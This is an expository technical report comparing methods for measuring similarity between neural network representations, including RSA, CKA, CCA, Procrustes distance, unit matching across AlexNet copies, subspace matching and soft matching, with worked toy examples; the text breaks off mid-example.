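# Graph and matching methods for comparing neural network representations, and their relation to representational similarity analysis

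## How two representations are compared, and what RSA measures

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit responds to the input with a number called its activation. A layer's activations for a fixed set of inputs make up its representation of those inputs. Machine learning researchers compare representations to find out how much of what a network learns depends on its random starting point, its architecture or its training data. Neuroscientists compare a network's representations with those of a brain area to test the network as a model of that area.

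Researchers have not agreed on a single way to compare two representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than thirty measures. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) observe that most measures belong to one of two families. Measures in the first family learn a mapping from the units of one network to the units of the other and score how well the mapping works. The second family does this without learning a mapping between units. Its best-known member is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures the distances between inputs within each network and then compares the two sets of distances. Methods that pair units, pair inputs or reduce a representation to a graph start from the same data as RSA but process it differently.

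### The trouble with subtraction

The data for a comparison is a response matrix $X$. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one stimulus, which is either a single input or a category of inputs averaged together. Each column holds one unit's responses to all the stimuli, which neuroscientists call the unit's tuning curve.

In a simple example, a layer has two units, and four stimuli, a, b, c and d, evoke the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). On a plot with one axis per unit, the stimuli are the corners of a square rotated by 45 degrees. Unit 1 has the tuning curve (1, 0, −1, 0) and unit 2 has (0, 1, 0, −1).

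A copy of the layer that lists its two units in the opposite order performs the same computation, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. But the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two matrices (the square root of the summed squared differences, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert$) is √8, about 2.83. A dead layer, with every activation at zero, is only 2 away from the original, so subtraction places it closer than an exact copy. Williams, Kunz and colleagues make the general point in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) that reordering units should count as no difference, but subtraction almost always registers one. Subtraction is also undefined if the two layers have different widths.

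Matching units is even harder when one of the representations comes from a brain. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, argues that a precise neuron-to-neuron mapping is unlikely to exist even between the same region in two members of one species. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) adds another difficulty because it records voxels, which are small blocks of tissue, rather than individual neurons, and no voxel naturally corresponds to any unit in a model.

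### RSA step by step

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed to go round the problem by giving up on the activations themselves. For each system, one computes the dissimilarity between the responses to every pair of stimuli. These numbers fill a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with the stimuli along both its rows and its columns. For the square, with ordinary Euclidean distance, the RDM is:

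| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | √2 | 2 | √2 |
| **b** | √2 | 0 | √2 | 2 |
| **c** | 2 | √2 | 0 | √2 |
| **d** | √2 | 2 | √2 | 0 |

The RDM is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so only six entries are informative: four equal to √2, for the sides of the square, and two equal to 2, for its diagonals. Its rows and columns correspond to stimuli rather than units, so a layer of two units and a layer of two thousand both yield a four-by-four RDM for these stimuli. Because the stimuli are in the same order in both RDMs, the matrices can be compared entry by entry. RSA correlates the entries above the diagonal of one RDM with the corresponding entries of the other.

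Kriegeskorte traces the idea to similarity analyses in mathematical psychology around 1970, and notes that Laakso and Cottrell compared the hidden units of small networks this way in 2000. The 2008 paper turned the idea into a general framework for relating brains, models and behaviour.

Two choices affect the result. The first is which distance to use. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list three popular ones: Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance (Euclidean distance after a linear recoding that evens out the noise), and correlation distance (one minus the Pearson correlation between two response patterns across units). The second choice is how to correlate the RDMs. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances, because a model may get that order right even when the measurement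 distorts the distances nonlinearly. Spearman's coefficient is the usual choice. When a model predicts many equal distances, they prefer a version of Kendall's coefficient that is less likely to rank an oversimplified model above the true one.

The original RSA procedure, correlation distance followed by Spearman correlation, is still commonly used. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, used it to compare hundreds of image networks with human fMRI, recordings from macaque cortex and human similarity judgments. Networks trained to sort images into as few as eight broad classes agreed with high-level visual cortex as well as, or better than, a network trained on 1,000 classes. Mehta and Bonner chose RSA because voxels, electrodes and network features do not correspond to one another, and because it fits no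 parameters to the brain data.

An RDM describes the geometry of a representation, meaning which stimuli it places far apart and which it places close together. A linear decoder reads out one weighted sum of the activations, so it reveals only a single projection of the activation patterns. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the full set of distances captures the information available in any linear projection, provided that the noise is equally large in all directions. An RDM does not show which units carry that information.

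The square illustrates this omission. Rotating it by 45 degrees moves a to (0.71, 0.71), b to (−0.71, 0.71), and the other two points correspondingly. Each stimulus now drives both units instead of one, so every tuning curve changes. But all six distances stay the same, so the RDMs are identical and RSA returns 1.

Rotation does not affect RSA with Euclidean distance, but it can affect RSA with the correlation distance of 2008. With only two units, the correlation distance between a (1, 0) and d (0, −1) in the original square is 0, because unit 1 exceeds unit 2 by 1 in both patterns. After the rotation, a has equal activations in both units, so its correlation with any other pattern is undefined. Two units are an extreme case, but correlation distance also depends on the axes in wide layers, so Klabunde and colleagues list the 2008 form of RSA as sensitive to rotation.

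### What each measure ignores

A change that leaves a measure's score the same is an invariance of that measure. Klabunde and colleagues set out six groups of changes for which researchers commonly want invariance:

| Change | What it does to the response matrix | Euclidean distances between stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders the columns | Unchanged |
| Orthogonal transformation | Rotates or reflects the cloud of stimuli | Unchanged |
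| Translation | Adds the same vector to every row | Unchanged |
| Isotropic scaling | Multiplies every entry by one positive number | All multiplied by that number |
| Invertible linear transformation | Stretches or shears the cloud without flattening it | Generally changed |
| Affine transformation | Combines an invertible linear transformation with a translation | Generally changed |

Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear one, so a measure that is invariant to a wider group is also invariant to the narrower groups within it.

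This report uses four other measures as reference points alongside RSA. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are matrices of responses to the same stimuli, with each column centered to have mean zero, which removes the effect of translations.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) resembles RSA but uses inner products between stimuli where RSA uses distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks:

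$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}.$$

CKA is unchanged by orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling. Its numerator equals the sum of products of matching entries in the two stimulus-by-stimulus matrices $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. It also equals the sum of squared inner products between every tuning curve in one network and every tuning curve in the other. For the square compared with itself, the four squared inner products are 4, 0, 0 and 4. For the square compared with its rotated copy, they are 2, 2, 2 and 2. The sum and the denominator are both 8 in each comparison, so CKA is 1 both times. The rotation spreads the same total over all the pairs of units, and CKA depends only on the total.

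Procrustes distance is what remains of the difference after the best rotation or reflection of one representation onto the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\,\lVert X-YQ\rVert ,$$

where $Q$ ranges over orthogonal matrices. In this form it ignores orthogonal transformations but not scale, although one can first normalise both matrices to the same size. If the widths differ, one pads the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or reduces both to a common width.

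Linear regression predicts each unit of $X$ as a weighted sum of the units of $Y$. The score is the share of variance explained, $R^2 = 1-\min_B \lVert X-YB\rVert^2/\lVert X\rVert^2$. Any invertible linear transformation of the predictor $Y$ leaves this score unchanged, but for the target $X$, only orthogonal transformations and scaling do.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of units in each network that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum in the other. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The score is the mean of these correlations, and it doesn't change under any invertible affine transformation of either representation.

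The table shows the value each measure gives for altered copies of the square. RSA here uses Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation. A value of 0 means identical in the first two rows, and 1 means identical in the rest.

| Measure | Units swapped | Rotated by 45° | All activations doubled | Unit 1 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 2.83 | 1.53 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.83 |
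| RSA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measures disagree in the last column. Tripling unit 1 stretches the square into a diamond with diagonals of 6 and 2 and sides of about 3.16. The diagonal from b to d was tied for the largest distance and is now the smallest, while the diagonal from a to c is still the largest. These two effects cancel, so RSA with Spearman's correlation gives exactly 0. With Pearson's correlation, RSA gives 0.32. CKA gives 0.78, and CCA finds no difference. All of these results are correct, but they reflect different decisions about whether the relative strength of two units matters.

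*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA is the same as linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, subtracts row and column means from each RDM, and compares the results by cosine similarity. Let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product between the responses to stimuli $i$ and $j$. Their squared Euclidean distance is $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$. The first term is constant along a row of the RDM and the second along a column, so subtracting row and column means removes both and leaves only a centred version of $-2K_{ij}$.

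Without the centring, RSA and CKA can give very different scores. Suppose two networks have one unit each, and their responses to three stimuli are 1, −1 and 0 in the first network and 1, 1 and −2 in the second. The tuning curves are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between the responses are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Their cosine similarity is 1/3, which Williams points out is the lowest uncentred score possible for three points in a plane, while their ordinary correlation is −1. The equivalence therefore holds for only one version of RSA, and Williams sets aside the rank-based versions because they are hard to analyse.

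Some analyses, such as clustering a large collection of networks, need a metric, which is a distance with three properties: it is zero exactly when the two representations are equivalent, it is the same in both directions, and the direct distance between two representations never exceeds the distance through a third (the triangle inequality). Procrustes distance has all three, but regression lacks the second. If network A has both units of the square and network B has only unit 1, A predicts B perfectly, while B explains only half the variance of A.

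CCA, CKA and RSA are symmetric, but Williams and colleagues note that they violate the triangle inequality when used as distances. In the same small networks, the full square has a CKA of 0.71 with each single unit, while the two single units have a CKA of 0 with each other. If the distance is one minus CKA, each unit is 0.29 from the full square, so going from one unit to the other through the square covers 0.59 (before rounding, each step is slightly more than 0.29), which is less than the direct distance of 1. Taking the arccosine of the scores instead fixes this. The distances become angles of 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the inequality because the two smaller angles sum to the largest.

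### Ignoring too little and ignoring too much

Subtracting one representation from another includes every difference between them, even differences that have no meaning. One argument for ignoring all invertible linear transformations, which Kornblith and colleagues credit to earlier work by Raghu and others, is that the next layer can undo them. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. According to this argument, a measure should not depend on changes that don't affect the network's behaviour.

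Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a score ignores every invertible linear transformation, and a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, the score is the same for all full-rank representations, which means practically all of them. The proof is short when the numbers of units and stimuli are equal. Both response matrices are then square and invertible, so $A=X^{-1}Y$ exists, is invertible, and maps $X$ onto $Y$. A score that ignores $A$ therefore does not distinguish $X$ from $Y$. Centring the responses lowers the required number of units by one. For example, four stimuli in a layer of three units form a tetrahedron, and some affine transformation maps any tetrahedron onto any other, so CCA returns 1 for every such pair. This problem can arise in practice because some convolutional layers (the standard type in image networks) have more units than the training set has examples.

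More stimuli would fix that failure, but Kornblith and colleagues raise another objection that more data would not resolve. Different linear transformations affect training differently, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the activations. A score that ignores stretching discards this shared structure, so it cannot distinguish two networks that agree only in their large components from two that agree only in their small ones. Kornblith and colleagues therefore choose invariance to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling. In their experiments, CKA identified which layer of one network corresponded to which layer of another trained from a different random start, while earlier measures based on CCA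 failed to do so.

The more freely a measure can align two representations, the more stimuli it also needs before the alignment reflects more than chance. Williams and colleagues found this in deep convolutional networks, where distances that ignored more differences between representations took more images to stabilize. One rotation-invariant distance, computed with every channel at every image position as a separate unit, was still rising at 10,000 images, the full test set of the CIFAR-10 image collection.

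So a measure's invariance trades off against its sensitivity, its ability to detect a given kind of difference, and no balance between the two suits every purpose. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) put this in terms of prediction in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Similarity depends on which maps may be used to predict from a representation, so two representations that differ under a rigid set of maps can be identical under a more flexible one. This seems the right way to read the table of scores for the square. Regression is suitable for measuring what a further linear layer could recover. If noise limits the readout, the lengths of the distances matter, and RSA or CKA is more suitable. Mehta and Bonner repeated their brain comparison with regression, which can freely reweight a network's features, and saw similar trends.

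### The RDM as a graph

An RDM is also a graph whose nodes are the stimuli. An edge joins every pair of stimuli, and its weight is the distance between them. For $n$ stimuli there are $n(n-1)/2$ edges, or six for the square example. RSA uses the stimulus labels to match the nodes of two such graphs, then correlates the weights of the matching edges. It therefore uses every edge, requires known labels, and takes stimuli as the nodes. Dropping any one of these features gives a different kind of method.

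One can discard or transform edges. A neighbour graph, for example, keeps only the edges from each stimulus to its few closest others. With two neighbours each, the square keeps its sides and loses its diagonals. Stretching unit 1 by 50% changes the distances but not the neighbour graph, because each side is still shorter than either diagonal. The graph first changes when the stretch exceeds a factor of √3, where b and d become each other's nearest neighbours. Comparing neighbour graphs is therefore insensitive to moderate distortion of the distances, which is an advantage if one doesn't trust the distances but otherwise discards useful information.

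Swapping the labels a and b in one copy of the square lowers RSA from 1 to −0.5, although the shape is the same. Stimulus matching ignores the labels and looks for the pairing of nodes that makes the two RDMs agree best, so it recovers the shape without them. However, eight of the 24 ways to label the four corners give the same RDM, one for each symmetry of the square, and no method that uses only the distances could choose among them. To find a unique pairing, matching therefore relies on real representations being less regular than the square.

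Alternatively, the nodes can be the units of the two networks, with an edge from each unit in one network to each unit in the other, weighted by the correlation between their tuning curves. Unit matching then searches for the pairing with the highest correlations. This restores the information about individual units that RSA discards in its first step. For the square and its rotated copy, where RSA and CKA are both 1, the best one-to-one pairing reaches an average correlation of only 0.71. Whether this drop matters depends on whether individual units are meaningful. The axes clearly matter in an example from Klabunde and colleagues, where the axes of word representations run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these representations preserves the distances between words but loses the meaning of each axis.

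## Pairing individual units across four AlexNets

A high RSA score does not show whether any unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for such counterparts among four copies of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained the copies, Net1 to Net4, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. All four reached almost the same top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the network's top-ranked category is correct), from 58.65% to 58.84%.

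AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides each of its filters over the whole image, and Li and colleagues counted each filter's output, called a channel, as one unit. Conv1 has 96 channels with 55 × 55 positions each, so every image adds 3,025 values to a conv1 unit's tuning curve. In the original AlexNet, some channels received input from only half of the preceding layer because the network ran on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed this division so that any grouping among the units would come from training.

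"Convergent Learning" correlates every unit of a layer in one network with every unit of the same layer in another, using their activations on the ImageNet validation set. For conv1 this gives a 96-by-96 table. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the activations, so a unit has a correlation of 1 with a copy whose activations are all doubled.

### Two ways to pair the units

The table is a weighted bipartite graph, in which every edge joins a unit of one network to a unit of the other. Li and colleagues chose edges from it in two ways. In a semi-matching, each unit of Net1 takes the Net2 unit with which it correlates most, even if other units have already taken the same partner. In a one-to-one matching, every unit in both networks has exactly one partner, and the total correlation is as large as this allows:

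$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{i} c_{i,\pi(i)},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of Net1 and unit $j$ of Net2, and $\pi$ ranges over all permutations of the units.

A made-up pair of two-unit layers shows the difference:

| | Unit B1 | Unit B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit A1** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Unit A2** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Semi-matching sends both A1 and A2 to B1, for a total of 1.7. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6. Starting a one-to-one matching with the strongest edge, A1–B1, would force A2 onto B2 and reduce the total to 1.0. A semi-matching never has a lower total than a one-to-one matching, but its result can change with the direction of matching.

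Finding the best permutation is called the assignment problem. With 96 units there are about 10¹⁵⁰ permutations, far too many to try. Li and colleagues say they used the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, whose co-inventor John Hopcroft is one of the paper's authors. But that algorithm ignores edge weights and finds the largest possible set of edges with no endpoint in common. In a table of correlations, every unit has an edge to every unit in the other network, so every permutation pairs all 96 units and Hopcroft–Karp could return any of them.

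The standard solution to the weighted problem is the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. It minimizes the total cost of the pairing, where the cost of each pair can be one minus its correlation. Every permutation uses exactly one entry from each row and column, so subtracting a constant from a whole row or column lowers the total cost of all permutations equally and does not change which is best. In the example, the costs are 0.1 and 0.2 for A1, and 0.2 and 0.9 for A2. Subtracting the smallest entry of each row leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.7). Subtracting 0.1 from the second column then leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.6). Pairing A1–B2 and A2–B1 now uses only zeros, so it is optimal. Larger tables need further rounds of subtraction, and the running time grows with the cube of the number of units. Within a round, Hopcroft–Karp can help find a full set of zeros, one in each row and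 column.

The error is probably only in the paper's description of the method. Most conv1 units have the same partner in the published one-to-one matching as in the semi-matching, which would be very unlikely if the algorithm had ignored the correlations.

### Which units recur

In conv1, the semi-matching correlations between Net1 and Net2 range from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. If the two layers were random rotations of each other, and the units within each layer were uncorrelated and had equal variance, a unit's best match would typically have a correlation of about 0.25. Real conv1 units are correlated with one another, which would raise that figure somewhat, but not to near 1.

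Deeper layers match less well:

| Layer | Channels | Net1 units with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

Li and colleagues say at one point that conv1 and conv5 have the best matches, but they also write that conv1 and conv2 are more convergent than the three later layers. Their counts seem a safer guide than these statements, and by those counts conv2 matches much better than conv5.

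When the two kinds of matching give a unit different partners, the one-to-one partner is often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may devote different numbers of units to the same features. If Net1 has six filters for faces and Net2 has five, one-to-one matching has to pair one of the six with an almost unrelated filter.

Correlation captures only linear dependence, so the study repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whether or not the relationship is linear. Mutual information was estimated from histograms of 60,000 random activation samples. Seven of the eight best-matched conv1 pairs stayed the same.

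### Units without a partner

A unit can lack a partner because the other network has not learned its feature, or because the other network spreads the feature over several units. The square of four stimuli and its copy rotated by 45 degrees are a pure case of spreading. Their units correlate as follows:

| | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original unit 1** | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| **Original unit 2** | −0.707 | 0.707 |

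The best one-to-one matching pairs units that have the same number and gives a mean correlation of 0.707, although the RSA score is 1. The other permutation gives a mean correlation of 0.

Tripling unit 1's activations lowers RSA with Spearman's correlation to 0 but leaves the mean matched correlation at 1, because each unit still has a perfectly correlated partner. So although rotation affects unit matching and not RSA, unit matching is not simply a stricter version of RSA, because it ignores the relative strength of units. Differences in strength occur in practice. In conv2, Li and colleagues found a unit for horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8 in Net1, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 averaged about 27.

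To find out how many units each feature was spread across in the real networks, they trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other. The training objective penalized the absolute size of the weights (LASSO), which drives most weights to exactly zero unless they improve the prediction. If units correspond one to one, the map needs only one nonzero weight per predicted unit, whereas an arbitrary rotation of the layer needs nearly all the weights.

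In the first two layers, predicting a unit required few source units. In conv1, a penalty of 0.001 set most weights to zero but raised the prediction error only from 0.170 to 0.172. A somewhat stronger penalty raised the error to 0.235 and left an average of 4.7 of the 96 source units for each predicted unit. In conv2, the penalty of 0.001 raised the error from 0.372 to 0.392 and left an average of 2.5 of the 256 source units. Very strong penalties raised the error to about 0.5 in every layer, presumably because almost no weights remained nonzero. Compared with that level, the conv1 predictions are good and the conv2 predictions are mediocre.

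Li and colleagues conclude that these two layers mix a local code, in which single units represent features that other networks also learn, with a slightly distributed code, in which a few units share a feature. This is the paper's most useful result for judging RSA, which treats all rotations of a layer as equivalent. The early layers of these networks differ in a much more limited way, mostly by a reordering of units and mixing within small groups.

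For conv3 to conv5, the error was high even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues draw no conclusion from these layers. Poor training of the map is a likely cause. An unpenalised map can use any weights that a penalised one can, so it should fit at least as well. In conv5, however, its error was 0.484, compared with 0.436 for the map trained with a penalty of 0.001.

### Clustering a graph of both networks' units

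The last technique in the paper looks for groups of units directly. It uses one graph whose nodes are the units of both networks. An edge joins two units, from the same network or different ones, if their correlation exceeds a threshold, and the edge's weight is that correlation. A good clustering has heavy edges inside groups and light edges between them.

Spectral clustering finds such groups from the graph's Laplacian matrix, $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the edge weights and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each node's total weight. If one assigns a number $v_j$ to every node $j$, then

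$$v^{\top}Lv=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}w_{jk}(v_j-v_k)^2 .$$

This sum is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues assign numbers in this way, and $k$ of them give each unit $k$ coordinates. K-means clustering then groups units with nearby coordinates. Li and colleagues used 40 clusters for conv1 and 100 for each of the other convolutional layers, and split clusters that came out too large.

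The clusters often contain different numbers of units from each network. In one, four units of Net1 and three of Net2 all respond to green objects, which fits the explanation for the poor one-to-one partners. Other clusters contain units from only one network. The method does not force every unit to have a counterpart, but its results depend on the number of clusters and the threshold, which the researcher chooses.

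### Groups that span the same space

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), Wang, Hu and colleagues, again including Hopcroft, called these techniques somewhat heuristic and replaced them with a definition. They represent a unit $v$ by its activation vector $z_v$, which contains its responses to all inputs, and a group of units by the span of their vectors, which is the set of all weighted sums of them. If two groups have the same span, the next layer can obtain the same signals from either.

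A group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other form a match with tolerance $\epsilon$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, if

$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x,\mathrm{span}(z_Y))\le\epsilon\lVert z_x\rVert\ \text{ for all } x\in X,\qquad \mathrm{dist}(z_y,\mathrm{span}(z_X))\le\epsilon\lVert z_y\rVert\ \text{ for all } y\in Y.$$

Each unit in $X$ equals a weighted sum of the units in $Y$, with a squared error of at most $\epsilon^2$ times the unit's squared length, and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ swapped. When $\epsilon=0$, $X$ and $Y$ have the same span.

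The union of two matches is also a match, because adding units to a group can only enlarge its span and bring it closer to the units it has to reproduce. Wang and colleagues call the union of all matches the maximum match, and it measures how much of the two layers corresponds. A simple match is a non-empty match that is not a union of smaller matches. Every match is a union of simple matches, so the sizes of the simple matches show how finely the correspondence can be divided. Many simple matches with one unit on each side would mean that the networks correspond unit by unit.

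For the square and its rotated copy, both layers span the same plane, so the maximum match contains all four units. At any tolerance below 0.707, no single unit reproduces another, so the only simple match is the whole set. If the copy only swaps its units, the maximum match is the same, but it splits into two simple matches, each containing one unit from each layer. The definition separates what two layers share from how they divide it among units. RSA does not separate these properties, and a one-to-one matching score combines them.

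The algorithm for the maximum match starts with all units of both layers. It removes any unit that the remaining units of the other network fail to reproduce within the tolerance, and repeats until no unit fails. A removed unit cannot belong to any match, since every possible partner group was still available when it failed. (The published pseudocode compares the distance with $\epsilon$ alone, which agrees with the definition only for vectors of length 1.)

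To find a simple match that contains a given unit, the algorithm starts from the maximum match and tries deleting units one at a time. After each deletion it recomputes the maximum match among the remaining units, and it keeps the smaller result if that still contains the given unit. With a non-zero tolerance, a unit can belong to several such minimal matches, and listing them all can take a very long time. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues ran a randomised version of the algorithm several times for each unit and collected the matches it found.

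Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts for each of several VGG and ResNet architectures, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most convolutional layers, the maximum match contained very few of the units, and in deep networks almost none. Layers near the input matched better, as did layers near the output in networks with high accuracy. They attribute this to the shared input data and correct answers. Even in those layers, simple matches with few units were rare. They conclude that almost no single unit or small set of units learns a similar representation in two networks.

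Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier study comes from the threshold. If activations have mean zero, a match between two single units requires a correlation of at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$ in absolute value, which is 0.87 for a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.5$. A correlation of 0.5, which 92% of conv4 units in Net1 did not reach, would pass only with a tolerance of 0.87 or more. By either standard, the middle layers contain few units with close counterparts. The count is also all-or-nothing, so with a tolerance of 0.5, a unit that the other network reproduces to 60% counts the same as one it does not reproduce at all. Removing a unit that fails also shrinks the span available for reproducing the other network's units, so one failure can lead to more.

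The findings for the first layers are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues found near-perfect single counterparts for units in conv1, whereas Wang and colleagues found few small matches near the input. The studies used different architectures and different measures, so we can't tell from their results which difference explains the disagreement. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learn different representations or subspace matching is the wrong way to measure similarity. The possibility that the measure is wrong deserves weight, since Kornblith and colleagues could identify corresponding layers across random initializations with CKA, which counts partial similarity and gives the most weight to large components.

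### Unit matching after 2018

Later work has mostly kept the assignment problem and changed the similarity measure. *ISBC* (2026) compresses text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a passage) into sixteen binary features. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair features from different embedding models by their normalised mutual information. Unlike correlation, this measure gives a high score to two features that always take opposite values. Clustering the graph of positively related pairs produced ten groups with features from all five models and one group with features from four.

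Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, compares ReLU units only by which inputs activate them. A ReLU unit outputs zero unless its summed input is positive, and its activation region is the set of inputs for which that sum is positive. The dissimilarity of two units is the Jaccard distance between their regions. Among the sampled inputs that activate at least one of the two units, this is the fraction that activate only one. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the units of two layers so that the total distance is as low as possible, and the mean distance over the pairs is the distance between the layers. Comparing regions over a large sample is slow, so Kutomanov estimates the Jaccard distances from short random summaries of each region.

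Like correlation, this measure is unaffected by a unit's scale, but it is also unaffected by differences among positive activations. If the numbers in the square example are summed inputs, unit 1 is active only for stimulus a and rotated unit 1 is active for a and d, so their distance is 0.5. The best pairing of the square with its rotated copy also has a mean distance of 0.5, so the method detects rotation.

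Kutomanov tested it on two networks with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which had learned to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. The reported distance between the hidden layers is 0.17, though the pair distances in the paper average 0.18. Half of the pairs have an exact distance below 0.1, and two have distances above 0.8. Kutomanov interprets this as a relatively high degree of similarity, but that is hard to judge without a comparison. Each region in this test is one side of a line in a plane, so with 32 lines to choose from, even untrained networks might have many closely matched pairs.

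*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) later extended the work on convergent learning to dozens of vision models and thousands of pairs of layers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews this literature and reports that one-to-one matching scores are meaningfully above chance.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the test on language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They kept a pair of units only if each was the other's best match by correlation across all layers. In the small table above, this rule would keep A1–B1 and leave A2 and B2 without partners. Untrained networks produced few such pairs, and the number of pairs did not grow systematically with the size of these networks.

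In trained networks, the number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with fifty times as many units has about ten times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction is smaller in larger models. Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for units. A network represents more features than it has units, and only the features that reduce its error most get a unit to themselves. The other units carry mixtures of features that differ from one training run to the next. This would also explain why some AlexNet units have near-perfect partners in other networks and others have none.

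The explanation implies that shared units should respond more selectively than others. To illustrate this, Dravid and colleagues used a single shared unit from a language model to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages. The unit's F1 score, which combines the share of JavaScript functions found with the share of selected functions that were JavaScript, was 0.98 out of 1. An unshared unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

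## Soft matching between networks of different widths

One-to-one matching works only if the two layers have the same number of units, which rules out most comparisons between architectures and almost every comparison with a brain area. Semi-matching works for layers of any width, but its result depends on which network you start from. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) solves both problems by allowing each unit to be matched fractionally to several units in the other network.

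### From permutations to transport plans

Suppose first that both layers have $N$ units, with tuning curves $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ as the columns of $X$ and $Y$. A permutation matrix is a square matrix of zeros and ones with a single 1 in every row and column, and multiplying $Y$ by one reorders its units. The one-to-one matching distance is the Procrustes distance with the rotation restricted to permutations:

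$$d_{1:1}(X,Y)=\min_{P}\lVert X-YP\rVert=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^{2}}.$$

The two forms agree because $P_{ij}$ is 1 when units $i$ and $j$ are paired and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only the squared distances between paired units.

The second form still makes sense if the entries of $P$ are fractions. A doubly stochastic matrix has non-negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. For two units, every such matrix has $t$ on the diagonal and $1-t$ off it, with $t$ between 0 and 1. These matrices form a line segment whose ends are the two permutations. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem states that, for any $N$, the doubly stochastic matrices form a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are exactly the permutation matrices. The objective is linear in $P$, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum at some corner, so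 some permutation is still optimal when fractions are allowed.

Fractions become necessary when the widths $N_x$ and $N_y$ differ. Khosla and Williams give each unit of $X$ a weight of $1/N_x$ and each unit of $Y$ a weight of $1/N_y$, so that both layers have a total weight of 1. The soft matching distance is

$$d_T(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^{2}},$$

where $P$ can now be any matrix of non-negative entries with row sums of $1/N_x$ and column sums of $1/N_y$. This is a transport problem. Each unit of $X$ is a warehouse holding $1/N_x$ of the stock, each unit of $Y$ is a shop that needs $1/N_y$ of it, and the cost of shipping from one to the other is the squared distance between their tuning curves. The matrix $P$ is the shipping plan. With equal widths, the best plan is a permutation divided by $N$, and $d_T$ is the one-to-one distance divided by $\sqrt N$.

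The square of four stimuli gives a small example. Suppose a wider layer contains unit 1 twice and unit 2 once. The best plan from the original layer is:

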